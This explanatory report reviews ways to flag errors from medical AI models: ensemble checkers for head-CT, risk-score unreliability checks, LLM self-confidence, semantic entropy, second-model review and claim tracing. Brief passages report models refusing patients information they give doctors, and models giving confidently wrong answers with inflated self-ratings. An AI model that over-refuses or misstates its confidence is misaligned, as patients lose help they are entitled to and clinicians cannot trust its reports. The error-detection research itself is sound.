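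The primary model's errors can also change from one hospital to another. With the cut-off chosen at the NIH, one network detected 42% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH and under 1% at Stanford. It still ranked Stanford images with oedema well above most others, so a new cut-off would have fixed much of the problem. The NIH record would have shown that the network missed more than half of oedema cases, but not that it would miss nearly all of them at Stanford. A hospital that buys a model with an error predictor should therefore test the predictor on local cases.

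#### Errors in outlines

Many imaging tools outline an organ or tumour, a task called *segmentation*. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) describes error predictors that mark the parts of an outline likely to be wrong, so the clinician doesn't have to check the whole image. It notes that these predictors don't determine how much of an image a reviewer should see, or how many errors would stay hidden. If the model misses a structure entirely, there may be nothing to score. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) excludes such structures from its detection scores and reports them separately as undetectable failures.

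### Making a second risk estimate

Most clinical prediction models give a single risk with no indication of its uncertainty, as Riley notes in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*. A hospital that uses one usually can't get the training data either. Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, designed a check that needs only summary statistics of the original patients. They tested it on the GRACE score, which estimates the risk of dying within six months of a heart attack or a related emergency. It works as follows:

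1. Take the averages and the covariances (how the characteristics vary together) of the patients who died, and fit a multivariate bell curve to them. Do the same for the survivors.
2. Draw at least a million simulated patients from each curve and calculate their GRACE risks.
3. For a new patient's predicted risk, compare how often that value occurs in the two simulated groups. Combine this ratio with the overall death rate to get a second estimate.
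4. Subtract one estimate from the other and ignore the sign. The result is the *unreliability score*.

Suppose GRACE gives a patient a 40% risk of death, and this value is 15 times as common among the simulated deaths as among the simulated survivors. With an overall death rate of 7%, the odds of death are (0.07 / 0.93) × 15, or about 1.13, which is a probability of 53%. The unreliability score is the difference between the two risks, 0.13. Myers and colleagues advise caution when the score is above 0.11, the cutoff for the 1% of patients with the highest scores.

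The check was tested on samples from 29,286 patients whose data had not been used to build GRACE. Among the 1% of patients the check ranked highest, GRACE underestimated the risk of death, and its accuracy and discrimination were worse than for everyone else. An older measure, which compares how far a patient is from past patients who had each outcome, did not pick out a group with clearly worse accuracy or discrimination. For a second model, which predicted stroke in hospital, discrimination fell in the flagged group, but the loss of accuracy wasn't statistically significant in a dataset with very few strokes.

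The result is less impressive than it appears because the formula used in the test bases the second estimate only on the predicted risk. Two patients with the same GRACE risk therefore always get the same unreliability score, however different they are. This means the check can find ranges of predicted risk where the model is unreliable, but it can't find the kinds of patient the model tends to get wrong. Some of the loss of discrimination may also occur simply because patients with similar predicted risks are harder to rank. A low unreliability score doesn't mean the prediction is right, since both estimates use the same patient characteristics and can both be wrong if those characteristics are poor predictors of a patient's risk.

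### Comparing the output with five other models

Fang and colleagues call their head-CT check the Ensembled Monitoring Model, or EMM. They trained its five neural networks on 18,370 scans from a public competition, about 41% of which showed bleeding, and tested them on the 2,919 Stanford scans. Each network separately labels the scan "bleed" or "no bleed". The EMM then counts how many of the five labels match the commercial product's and shows the radiologist one of three confidence levels.

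| Networks that agree with the product | Product's output is "bleed" | Product's output is "no bleed" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Increased confidence | Increased confidence |
| 3 or 4 | Similar confidence | Similar confidence |
| 1 or 2 | Decreased confidence | Similar confidence |
| 0 | Decreased confidence | Decreased confidence |

Fang and colleagues chose these thresholds based on radiologists' advice and the product's accuracy at each level of agreement. The rule for "no bleed" is stricter, which limits false alarms.

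#### When all five networks agree

*npj Digital Medicine* published the study in October 2025. On 138 scans, all five networks agreed with a wrong reading. The earlier preprint describes these silent failures as 4% of all scans (4.7% by its own counts), but they were 23% of the product's 592 errors. For a radiologist who has just seen "increased confidence", the relevant error rate is 8.5% (138 of the 1,617 readings with full agreement). The product was wrong on 20% of all scans, so its readings were less likely to be wrong when all five networks agreed.

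In the preprint, full agreement was also less reliable for "no bleed" readings than for "bleed" readings. Of the fully agreed readings, 117 of 964 "no bleed" readings (12%) were wrong, compared with 21 of 653 "bleed" readings (3%). However, bleeding was unusually common in this collection. If the prevalence were 5% and the detection rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of the fully agreed "no bleed" readings would be wrong.

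#### How the benefit changes with prevalence

Fang and colleagues estimated what would happen if radiologists reread every scan marked "decreased confidence" and got every one right. The last two columns of the table are rough calculations from their figures.

| Bleeding prevalence | Product's output | Relative accuracy gain | False-alarm rate | Errors flagged per 1,000 scans | False alarms per 1,000 scans |
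|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Bleed | 4.7% | 0.89% | 8 | 9 |
| 15% | Bleed | 11% | 0.45% | 10 | 5 |
| 5% | Bleed | 38% | 0.14% | 11 | 1 |
| 30% | No bleed | 3.4% | 1.1% | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | No bleed | 1.4% | 1.3% | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | No bleed | 0.41% | 1.4% | 4 | 14 |

The published percentages are hard to compare because they seem to have different denominators. The gain is relative to the product's accuracy on one type of output, while the false-alarm figures are consistent with each other only if they are shares of all scans. At 5% prevalence, for example, 50 of 1,000 patients have a bleed and the product finds about 30. A relative gain of 38% then means that radiologists correct about 11 wrong "bleed" readings. That gives about 11 useful flags to one or two false alarms, which is still a very good ratio, though much smaller than 38 to 0.14.

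Warnings on "bleed" outputs become more useful as bleeding becomes rarer, because a larger share of those outputs is wrong. At 5% prevalence, the product would produce about 36 false "bleed" readings alongside the 30 correct ones. Warnings on "no bleed" outputs become less useful as bleeding becomes rarer. At 5%, the product would miss about 20 bleeds, and the EMM would flag only four of them while raising 14 false alarms.

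The strict thresholds also miss most errors. A rule that flags any disagreement catches 77% of the product's errors in the Stanford collection, while "decreased confidence" would catch roughly 21% of them at 30% prevalence and 27% at 5%. That is weak protection for a hospital mainly worried about missed bleeds, though it produces only about 30 to 50 flags per 1,000 scans.

#### What it takes to build

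The EMM doesn't need access to the product's internal workings, but it needs labelled scans for each new task. In the Stanford tests, the benefit of more training data began to level off after about 10,000 scans, and four or five networks were enough. At 5% prevalence, smaller networks or less training data worked better than the full version. Fang and colleagues suspect that the large networks had adapted too closely to the 41% prevalence in their training data. In their policy brief, they add that performance differed by gender, age and race.

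### Why independent models miss the same cases

If the five networks made their mistakes independently, silent failures would almost never happen. Suppose each network missed one bleed in five. The chance that all five missed a given bleed would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. At that rate, all five networks would be expected to miss fewer than one of the 532 bleeds that the product missed, but all five missed 117 of them.

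The difficulty came from the scan, even though the networks were separate. A tiny bleed changes very few pixels, so every model has little evidence of it. In 281 scans that Fang and colleagues annotated in detail, blood volume most influenced whether the networks agreed about a bleed. Calcification and some tumours cause false alarms because they look bright on CT, as fresh blood does. Models trained to associate bright patches with bleeding will tend to make the same mistake.

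Shared training adds to this, because all five EMM networks learned from the same scans and began from networks trained on the same everyday photographs. The commercial product's undisclosed training data may also include those scans. Fang and colleagues suggest adding artificial examples of faint bleeds and look-alikes to the training data, but they haven't tested this. A checker that uses different information, such as the patient's symptoms or an earlier scan, might repeat fewer of the product's mistakes.

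### Which signal detects errors best?

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, a 2022 benchmark by Bernhardt and colleagues, found no advanced score that consistently beat the model's own top probability at detecting errors across medical datasets. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, a benchmark by Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022), reached a similar result for image classification in general. The medical benchmark also found that a method's success at detecting unfamiliar images was a poor predictor of its success at detecting errors.

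In several newer studies, too, the model's own score usually detected errors better than other signals. On the positive findings of Chapagai and colleagues' two networks, the distance between the score and its cut-off was the best single signal of error in five of six comparisons, but its AUROC in those five was only 0.65 to 0.69. In Hanoi, 57% of one network's positive findings were wrong, as were 42% of the half furthest from the cut-off. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested whether a network's answer stays the same when the image changes slightly. This needed seven runs per image and made the networks about 8 to 15 times slower, yet it detected errors less well than ordinary confidence on all four datasets. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), another image-classification study, distance from the training data had an AUROC 0.10 below that of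 ordinary confidence.

*SpatialUQ* (2026) reports a contrasting result from a comparison of 14 detectors on 25,596 NIH chest X-rays. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.78, Monte Carlo dropout 0.54 and low confidence 0.38, which is worse than guessing. The study's own method, combined with other signals, scored 0.87. However, the study defined failures as the quarter of images with the largest squared error between the predicted probabilities and the truth. A hesitant prediction can't be very far from the truth, so this definition probably favours confident mistakes, which a confidence score misses. The ranking of detectors therefore depends partly on how a study defines an error.

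The best detector also depends on the task. *CUPID* (2026) estimates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. The aleatoric estimate detected errors best on a glaucoma dataset, while the epistemic estimate did best on skin lesions. For segmentation, Zenk and colleagues compared detectors on five public collections of 3D scans and found that disagreement within an ensemble did best. They measured agreement with the *Dice score*, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas. Two outlines of 100 pixels that share 80 have a Dice score of 0.8. The detector averages this score over all pairs of outlines from the ensemble, and a low average suggests a failure.

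Some of the strong results in this field may come from pooling scans from different hospitals. If a model fails on 50 of 100 scans at one hospital and 5 of 100 at another, a detector that rates every scan from the first hospital high-risk and every scan from the second low-risk would have a pooled AUROC of 0.78, although it can't tell a good output from a bad one at either hospital. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) identifies this problem in earlier work and ranks scans within each hospital instead. On MRI scans of the prostate and the hippocampus, its two distance scores were competitive with ensemble disagreement under this stricter test, and they don't need outlines from each ensemble member.

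## How can wrong answers from medical language models be flagged?

The head-CT product in the Stanford study has only two possible outputs, so a checking tool can compare labels. A language model can word the same correct answer in many ways, so a tool has to compare the meanings of answers, and it can get that comparison wrong. For example, it must treat "pulmonary embolism", "PE" and "a clot in the lung" as equivalent even though they share no words, and "history of stroke" and "no history of stroke" as opposites even though they differ by only one word.

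Long outputs are even harder to flag. A draft clinic note might contain 40 claims about symptoms, medicines and plans. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false, about a third of such notes will contain at least one false claim. A warning on the whole note would leave the doctor to re-check all 40 claims to find one or two errors, so a useful flag has to mark the doubtful claim.

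### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its own confidence, say from 1 to 10, and flag the low ratings. This is possible even with commercial models whose internal workings are hidden. But the rating is itself generated text, and it may be only weakly related to how often the model is right.

*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested models' self-ratings on answers to patients' questions about their radiology reports. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a rating of 8 or more out of 10 to 61.5% of its errors that threatened patients' safety, GPT-4o mini to 93.8% and Grok to 100%. Flagging every answer rated below 8 would therefore have caught none of Grok's dangerous errors and about 6% of GPT-4o mini's. The 12,000 answers came from only 200 reports at one hospital centre, and the models are now old.

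#### RadLE 2.0

Newer models have the same weakness on a benchmark called Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), from Ashoka University in India. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports results from the second version, which tested 16 models on 200 cases. For each case, the model gave a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4, or answered "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earned full points if correct and lost the same number if wrong, and "I don't know" scored zero. A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

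Google's Gemini 3 Pro got the most diagnoses right and nearly matched the radiologists' accuracy, but it didn't have the highest confidence-weighted score. Several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often. This was clearest for models trained for medicine and open-weight models (those anyone can download and run), which attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

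The scoring rule is fairly lenient, though. The maximum works out to 10 points per case, so a model that assigns a diagnosis a 60% probability but reports full confidence can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points, compared with zero for "I don't know". Answering "I don't know" therefore scores better only when a diagnosis is more likely wrong than right, whereas a hospital would want a warning at a much lower probability of error.

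RadLE 2.0 also has an index for handing cases over. It combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it answers, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a radiologist. Combining them matters because a model could avoid every error by answering nothing. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led this index, but a different model was the most accurate and a third had the best confidence-weighted score, so a hospital that chose by accuracy would not have got the model that was best at handing cases over.

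More capable models won't necessarily solve the problem. The Decoder reports that Grok 4.5 has more knowledge than its predecessor but also fabricates more, because it is more confident in its wrong answers. *Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology* (Yesil, 2026) likewise reports that larger clinical language models are more accurate on average but more prone to confident errors that contradict the evidence.

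### BODHI: making self-assessment a separate step

An MIT-led group designed BODHI to make a model assess its uncertainty before it replies. The framework needs no retraining, because it only changes the instructions that the model receives. Arslan and colleagues (2026) evaluate it in *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support*. The software runs the model twice:

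1. In the first pass, the model classifies the task, estimates its uncertainty, lists missing information, writes one or two clarifying questions and notes any danger signs.
2. In the second pass, it writes the reply that the clinician sees. The style of the reply depends on the model's confidence and the complexity of the case.

| | Model's confidence is high | Model's confidence is low |
|---|---|---|
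| **Simple case** | Proceed and monitor | Ask for clarification and review |
| **Complex case** | Stay watchful and offer alternatives | Escalate to a human expert |

Arslan and colleagues tested BODHI on 200 cases from HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations. As *Medmarks* (2026) explains, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the grading criteria for the full benchmark, and the hard subset contains conversations on which the leading models of the time scored below 32%. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more 'humble' AI* gives the scores before and after:

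| | GPT-4.1-mini, alone | With BODHI | GPT-4o-mini, alone | With BODHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2.5% | 19.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Replies with clarifying questions | 7.8% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 73.5% |

Scores for communication quality fell by about 12 percentage points for both models. The developers consider this an acceptable tradeoff, since a reply full of questions and caveats reads less smoothly than a confident one.

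BODHI is still unproven as a way of flagging errors. Because the model asks a question in 97% of its replies, the questions give clinicians almost no help in deciding which replies to distrust. The questions may well have been appropriate, since many hard cases lack important information, but a test of flagging would also need cases where the model has enough information and should answer. The choice between the four kinds of reply also relies on the model's estimate of its own confidence, which the radiology studies found very unreliable.

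The reported effect sizes are also easy to misread. Cohen's d, the average change divided by its standard deviation, was 11.56 for GPT-4.1-mini's overall score. Researchers usually call 0.8 large. With a gain of 16.6 points, a d of 11.56 implies a standard deviation of only 1.4 points. Scores on individual cases must vary far more than that, so the calculation probably used the averages of the five complete runs. If so, the large d reflects how little the gain varied between runs rather than a huge benefit in each case.

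The project's website, MIT Critical Data's *BODHI Framework*, calls the results preliminary. According to MIT News' *How to create "humble" AI*, the team is now introducing the framework to clinicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health. Maximin Lange, one of the developers, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the system should show its uncertainty so clinicians don't have to constantly second-guess a tool that sounds certain.

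A clarifying question can also be specific. In an example from Zikos and colleagues, a system lacks 12 hours of readings from a patient's glucose monitor, so it pauses its advice on insulin and asks the clinician to sync the monitor.

### Using the probabilities of individual words

A language model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the developer can see these probabilities, they can be used to measure confidence without relying on what the model writes about its own confidence. For a multiple-choice question, a developer can use the probability of the letter "B" much like an image model's probability of "bleed" and recalibrate it in the same way.

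Free-text answers are harder to flag correctly because their probability depends on wording as well as meaning. Suppose a model would answer "pulmonary embolism" 40% of the time, "PE" 35%, "a clot in the lung" 15% and "pneumonia" 10%. Its most likely wording has a probability of only 40%, although it would give the same diagnosis 90% of the time. A system that flags answers with a probability below 50% would flag this one because the probability of the diagnosis is split among three names for the same disease.

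Averaging over a long sentence can hide a doubtful word. A common summary is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

average = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a sentence about a prescription has 20 tokens, 19 of them with a probability of 99% and the dose with 30%, the geometric mean is 93%. A tool should therefore look separately at the tokens that matter most, such as doses, "left" and "right", and "no". Even then, a low probability might only mean that the model could have written "twice daily" instead of "every 12 hours".

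Many commercial models don't give hospitals these probabilities. The probabilities can also be misleading when a model reasons in writing before it answers. If the reasoning ends with "so this is an embolism", the model will give "embolism" a probability near 100% in its final answer, even if the reasoning could easily have reached a different conclusion.

### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

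A tool can check whether a model's reasoning could have gone another way by asking the same question several times. Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so an answer that is only slightly more likely than the alternatives will tend to change. *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models* asked each model the same questions about HIV treatment five times, resetting the chat each time because a model may repeat an earlier answer that is still in the chat.

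Even strong models vary between runs. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) ran one model three times, with the same settings, on the 50 cases of the benchmark's first version. It scored 29.5, 26 and 30, so some of its answers must have changed.

*Semantic entropy* turns this variation into a score. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. For a short answer, it works as follows:

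1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Use a language model to judge whether two answers each imply the other. If they do, they have the same meaning.
3. Group the answers by meaning and calculate the share of answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy of those shares, and flag the answer if the result is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the question is why a patient became breathless after surgery. Seven answers mean pulmonary embolism, two mean pneumonia and one means heart failure. The entropy is

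H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is a unit of entropy, like the bit, but based on natural logarithms. The entropy would be 2.30 nats if all ten answers had different meanings, and zero if they all meant embolism, no matter how the model worded them.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with others on five sets of questions, one of them biomedical. Its AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. At 0.79, a randomly chosen wrong answer still gets a lower score than a randomly chosen right one about a fifth of the time.

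The method only targets errors that vary between answers to the same question. If the patient has heart failure and the model answers "pulmonary embolism" ten times, all ten answers fall into one group with a share of 1, so the score is −1 × ln 1 = 0. A consistent mistake therefore gets the same perfect score as a consistent correct answer, and taking more samples won't help. A model can make such a mistake when its training texts contain an outdated recommendation or when the question leaves out a crucial fact.

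Taking more than ten samples helps detect uncertainty that ten miss by chance. If the model would give a different diagnosis 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of ten samples contains it. But each sample takes about as much computation as the original answer. For a note with 40 claims, a tool that checked each claim with ten sampled answers would need to generate 400 answers and also compare their meanings.

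If a flag's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, its precision also falls as models make fewer errors. On HealthBench Hard, OpenAI measured an error rate of 15.8% for its older model GPT-4o and 1.6% for GPT-5-thinking, released in 2025. If those rates applied to single answers, a flag that fired on 70% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones would catch about 111 errors and raise 84 false alarms per 1,000 GPT-4o answers, a precision of 57%. Per 1,000 GPT-5-thinking answers, the same flag would catch about 11 errors and raise 98 false alarms, a precision of 10%.

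### Changing the question

Besides asking the same question repeatedly, a tool can change details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answer options or the phrasing of a symptom, and flag the answer if its meaning changes. Researchers have mostly used such changes to test models before use, and not every test can be adapted to check answers during use.

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., 2025) replaced the correct option in 68 multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers". A model that had worked out the answer should pick the new option, while one that relied on familiar patterns might choose a wrong but familiar diagnosis. The study tested DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Accuracy fell for all six, with drops ranging from about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 to 38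 for Llama. The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. A hospital couldn't run this test on a live question, because it would already need to know the correct answer.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the clinical facts. They added typos, extra spaces, hesitant phrases or dramatic language, or changed or removed signs of gender. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med. After the changes, the models were about 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage their condition at home. Such changes could also be made to a live question. A runtime check could tidy up a badly typed message, ask the model again and warn the clinician if the advice switches from "see a doctor" to "stay at home".

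Neither study included a model from 2026, so their percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But two studies from 2026 found related problems. *IatroBench* (2026) compared how models answered the same clinical question when a doctor asked it and when a patient did. A model might give the doctor a schedule for tapering a drug but refuse to give it to the patient. Where a necessary action conflicted with the models' safety training, their answers to patients included it 13.1 percentage points less often than their answers to doctors. Rewording the question so that it comes from a doctor would expose this kind of error. Repeated sampling might miss it because the model may refuse the patient every time.

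*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* tested nine systems that answer questions about chest X-rays. Three ignored the image, and the five that used it consistently did so for only a minority of their decisions. The systems that ignored the image also reported high confidence on wrong answers. A tool could check whether a system relied on the image by asking again with a blank one and flagging any answer that stays the same. But a system might answer "no collapsed lung" to a blank image by default, so the check could also flag many correct readings of healthy lungs.

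There is little measured evidence that any of these checks improves on simpler signals, and a similar check for image classifiers did worse than ordinary confidence scores. An answer can also change for good reason, since "I think I have chest pain" and "I have chest pain" are slightly different complaints. When the advice changes, the clinician still has to work out which version is right.

### Checking by a second model

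A second language model can review the first one's answer. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* proposes having an independent model check every answer for invented or missing information, and having an expert review any discrepancy before the patient sees the answer. Developers also added a language model to the sepsis model COMPOSER to review uncertain predictions, and Penda Health's AI Consult, a language model tool used in Kenyan clinics, checks clinicians' own decisions.

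The simplest version is to ask both models the same question and flag any disagreement. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-v3 agreed on 66.8% of 10,456 questions drawn from clinical guidelines, so a hospital using one to check the other might flag about one in three answers. At least one model must be wrong in each disagreement, so if the two are about equally accurate, at least half of either model's flagged answers would be wrong. That precision is better than the 35% for the any-disagreement rule on head CTs, but a busy clinician could not review a third of all answers.

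Agreement between language models is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistake, as the head-CT networks did. Negative wording is a likely source of shared mistakes. GPT-4o-mini answered 56.3% of the same guideline questions correctly, but only 31.6% of those where the correct answer was "no". For example, it answered that dry needling (inserting thin needles into muscle) adds benefit to physical therapy for chronic neck pain, although the guideline stated that it doesn't.

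Alternatively, the second model can read a finished text and look for mistakes. *AI Spotters Catch Radiology Text Errors in Seconds* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a general-purpose model found more of the internal errors in radiology reports than radiologists did, and worked almost ten times faster. A report has an internal error if, for example, it describes a fracture in the left wrist and then concludes that the right one is broken. A model that finds more errors may also raise more false alarms, and this kind of check would miss a report that names the wrong wrist throughout.

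A model that reviews its own reasoning has the same limitation. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring* points out that self-review can't detect factual errors that are internally coherent. It can detect a mismatch between two doses in a plan, but not an incorrect dose that the model uses consistently.

A checker's size seems to matter less than what it can compare the text with. *RadMatch* (2026) uses a language model to match the findings in an AI-written radiology report against those in a reference report, and counts missed findings and unsupported claims. Of the eight models it tested, six agreed about equally well with radiologists' judgments on chest X-ray reports. GPT-6 Astra, the newest, was no better on the main chest X-ray test than Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model. For body CT, seven of the eight agreed with experts at least as well as experts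 agreed with one another. A hospital could therefore run a good checker on its own computers without sending reports outside. But no reference report exists when a radiologist first reads a scan, so a live checker needs something else to compare the text with.

### Tracing each claim to the record or transcript

For a note or summary, that something is often available. A tool can compare a visit note with the transcript of the conversation, and a discharge summary with the patient's record:

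1. Split the text into single claims, such as "takes metformin" and "no chest pain".
2. Search the transcript or record for the passages most relevant to each claim.
3. Use a language model to decide whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or don't mention it.
4. Flag every claim that the passages contradict or don't mention.

Checking the output against the transcript catches some errors that semantic entropy can't. If a model writes "allergic to penicillin" in all ten samples but nobody mentioned an allergy, the transcript still doesn't support the claim. The surgical monitoring framework proposes a similar check for general medical facts. It attaches a source to every dose, guideline recommendation and risk figure, and a separate checker looks for claims without one.

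In *VeriFact*, Chung and colleagues (2025) built such a tool for hospital summaries at Stanford and tested it on 13,290 statements about 100 patients. The tool agreed with the clinicians' consensus on up to 92.7% of statements, while individual clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%. These figures combine true and false statements, so they don't show how many errors the tool catches. If 90% of statements were true, a tool that approved everything would agree with the clinicians 90% of the time and catch no errors. The share of false statements the tool flags (sensitivity) and the share of its flags that are correct (precision) would be more informative.

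#### What note-writing assistants show

Note-writing assistants, or ambient scribes, record a visit and draft the clinician's note. Some link the draft to its source. In Abridge's product, for instance, a clinician can select part of the note, see the matching part of the transcript and play the recording. This makes it much faster to check a suspicious sentence, but it doesn't warn the clinician which sentences are likely to be wrong. Invented sentences can have links just as correct ones can, so the clinician still has to decide which links to open.

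Abridge also runs an automatic check before the clinician sees the draft. In *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* (2025), the company reports that its own model caught 97% of unsupported claims in a test set, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. An independent test would be more convincing, especially one that also counted the correct claims the checker wrongly rejected.

A link can point to the right passage even when the note misstates it. If the patient said, "I stopped taking the aspirin," and the note reads "takes aspirin", the link will lead to a sentence about aspirin, and a hurried reader might take that as confirmation. An automatic checker that handles negative wording poorly could make the same mistake.

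The transcript itself can also be wrong. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found invented phrases or sentences in the transcripts of about 1% of the audio segments they ran through OpenAI's Whisper software. If a note repeats an invented phrase, a tool that compares the note with the transcript will find no mismatch, and only checking the recording would reveal the error. Whisper has changed since those tests, but this limit applies to any version.

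Links are least helpful with omissions, since a missing sentence has no link to check. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for the scribe company Tortus, had clinicians review 450 AI-written notes. The clinicians found invented content in 1.47% of the notes' sentences and judged that the notes had wrongly left out 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences. They rated 84 of the inventions and 286 of the omissions as major, so checking every written claim perfectly would still have missed more than three-quarters of the major errors.

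To find omissions, a tool has to start from the transcript and check what is missing from the note. This is harder without false alarms, because a good note leaves out most of what people say in a consultation, and the tool has to identify which missing sentences mattered. *IatroBench* suggests that language models may be bad at this. When the study's structured evaluation found an omission that could harm the patient, its main AI judge detected no such harm in 86.6% of cases.

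## How can a flag be shown to work?

Developers usually test a flag on past cases from one or two hospitals and report how well it separated wrong outputs from right ones. This supports only the claim that the flag would have found errors in those cases. A hospital deciding whether to turn the flag on needs to know more, and each further claim requires a separate study.

| Claim | Study that could support it |
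|---|---|
| The flag finds the primary model's errors | Experts check outputs from past cases, both flagged and unflagged |
| It also does so at another hospital and in a later year | Experts repeat the check on new cases, with the flag's cut-off unchanged |
| It does so for each group of patients | Experts check enough errors from every group |
| Care improves because of it | A trial randomly assigns clinicians to work with or without the flag |

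Nearly all the studies described so far tested only whether a flag finds errors, and a few repeated the test at a second hospital.

### What each measure answers

The Stanford head-CT counts are enough to calculate three of the four main measures if any disagreement among the five checking models is treated as a flag.

| Measure | Stanford data | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flag sensitivity | 454 of 592 errors (77%) | What share of the errors does the flag catch? |
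| Flag precision | 454 of 1,302 flags (35%) | When a flag appears, how likely is the output to be wrong? |
| Error rate among unflagged outputs | 138 of 1,617 (8.5%) | When no flag appears, how likely is the output to be wrong? |
| Area under the risk–coverage curve | – | How well does the score rank outputs, before anyone picks a cut-off? |

The error rate among unflagged outputs matters most to a clinician who plans to skip the extra check. It means little without the overall error rate, which was 20% at Stanford. If a model is wrong on 1% of cases, even a useless flag leaves an error rate of 1% among the unflagged outputs.

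To calculate the area under the risk–coverage curve, an evaluator ranks the outputs from most to least confident. The evaluator then works out the error rate for the top output, the top two, the top three and so on, and averages these rates. Suppose two of ten outputs are wrong. The area is 0.03 if those two are ranked last, 0.49 if they are ranked first, and 0.2 on average if the order is random.

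This measure depends on the quality of both the flag and the primary model. A model that is wrong on 20% of cases but ranks its errors perfectly gets about 0.02, and so does a model that is wrong on 2% of cases and ranks them at random. The measure is therefore useful for comparing two scores on the same model and cases, but not for determining which of two products has the better flag.

### Why accuracy can rise when only the hard cases have gone

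Suppose a tool reads 1,000 head CTs. It is wrong on 2% of the 800 easy scans (16 errors) and on 20% of the 200 hard ones (40 errors), so its overall accuracy is 94.4%. If a flag marks every hard scan, accuracy on the unflagged scans is 98%, and the flag catches 40 of the 56 errors, a sensitivity of 71%.

These figures look good, but the flag contains no information about which of the hard scans the tool got wrong. A radiologist might also have recognised most of them as hard without help, for example because the patient had just had brain surgery.

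Someone still has to read the 200 hard scans. If radiologists are also wrong on 20% of them, the total is 56 errors, the same as before. If they are wrong on 10%, the total falls to 36, and if they are wrong on 30%, it rises to 76. Accuracy on the retained scans is 98% in all three cases. An evaluation should therefore count the final errors across all 1,000 patients, including those whose scans the tool passed to a person. The TRUECAM preprint on lung cancer, however, counts only the software's errors.

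An easy extra test is to compare the flag with a simple rule that marks the same number of outputs, such as "flag every scan taken after surgery". If the rule catches as many errors, the hospital doesn't need the more complicated tool.

### How many cases a study needs

The precision of an estimate of flag sensitivity depends on the number of errors in the study, because correct outputs contribute nothing to it. For an expected sensitivity p and a margin d on either side, the usual approximation is

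n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 80%, give or take 5 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 errors. The number of outputs that experts must check to find 246 errors depends on how often the primary model is wrong. The last column assumes that the group has the same error rate as everyone else.

| Primary model's error rate | Outputs to check | Outputs to check if a group makes up a tenth of patients |
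|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,230 | 12,300 |
| 5% | 4,920 | 49,200 |
| 1% | 24,600 | 246,000 |

The Stanford study had 592 errors, enough to estimate its 77% sensitivity to within about 3.4 points. The UK teleradiology audit found only 16 missed bleeds. If a flag had caught 12 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 93%.

Researchers can get more errors by choosing a collection with a lot of disease, such as Stanford's. The flag's sensitivity may carry over to ordinary practice if the errors there are similar, but its precision and the error rate among unflagged outputs won't, because both depend on how common errors are.

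Showing that unflagged outputs are safe takes fewer cases. If their true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no errors in 300 therefore gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. One error in the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

But finding no errors in 300 unflagged outputs may have nothing to do with the flag. If the primary model is wrong on only 0.5% of all outputs, 300 outputs picked at random have a 22% chance of containing no errors. A hospital also needs to know the error rate among flagged outputs before it can conclude that the flag works.

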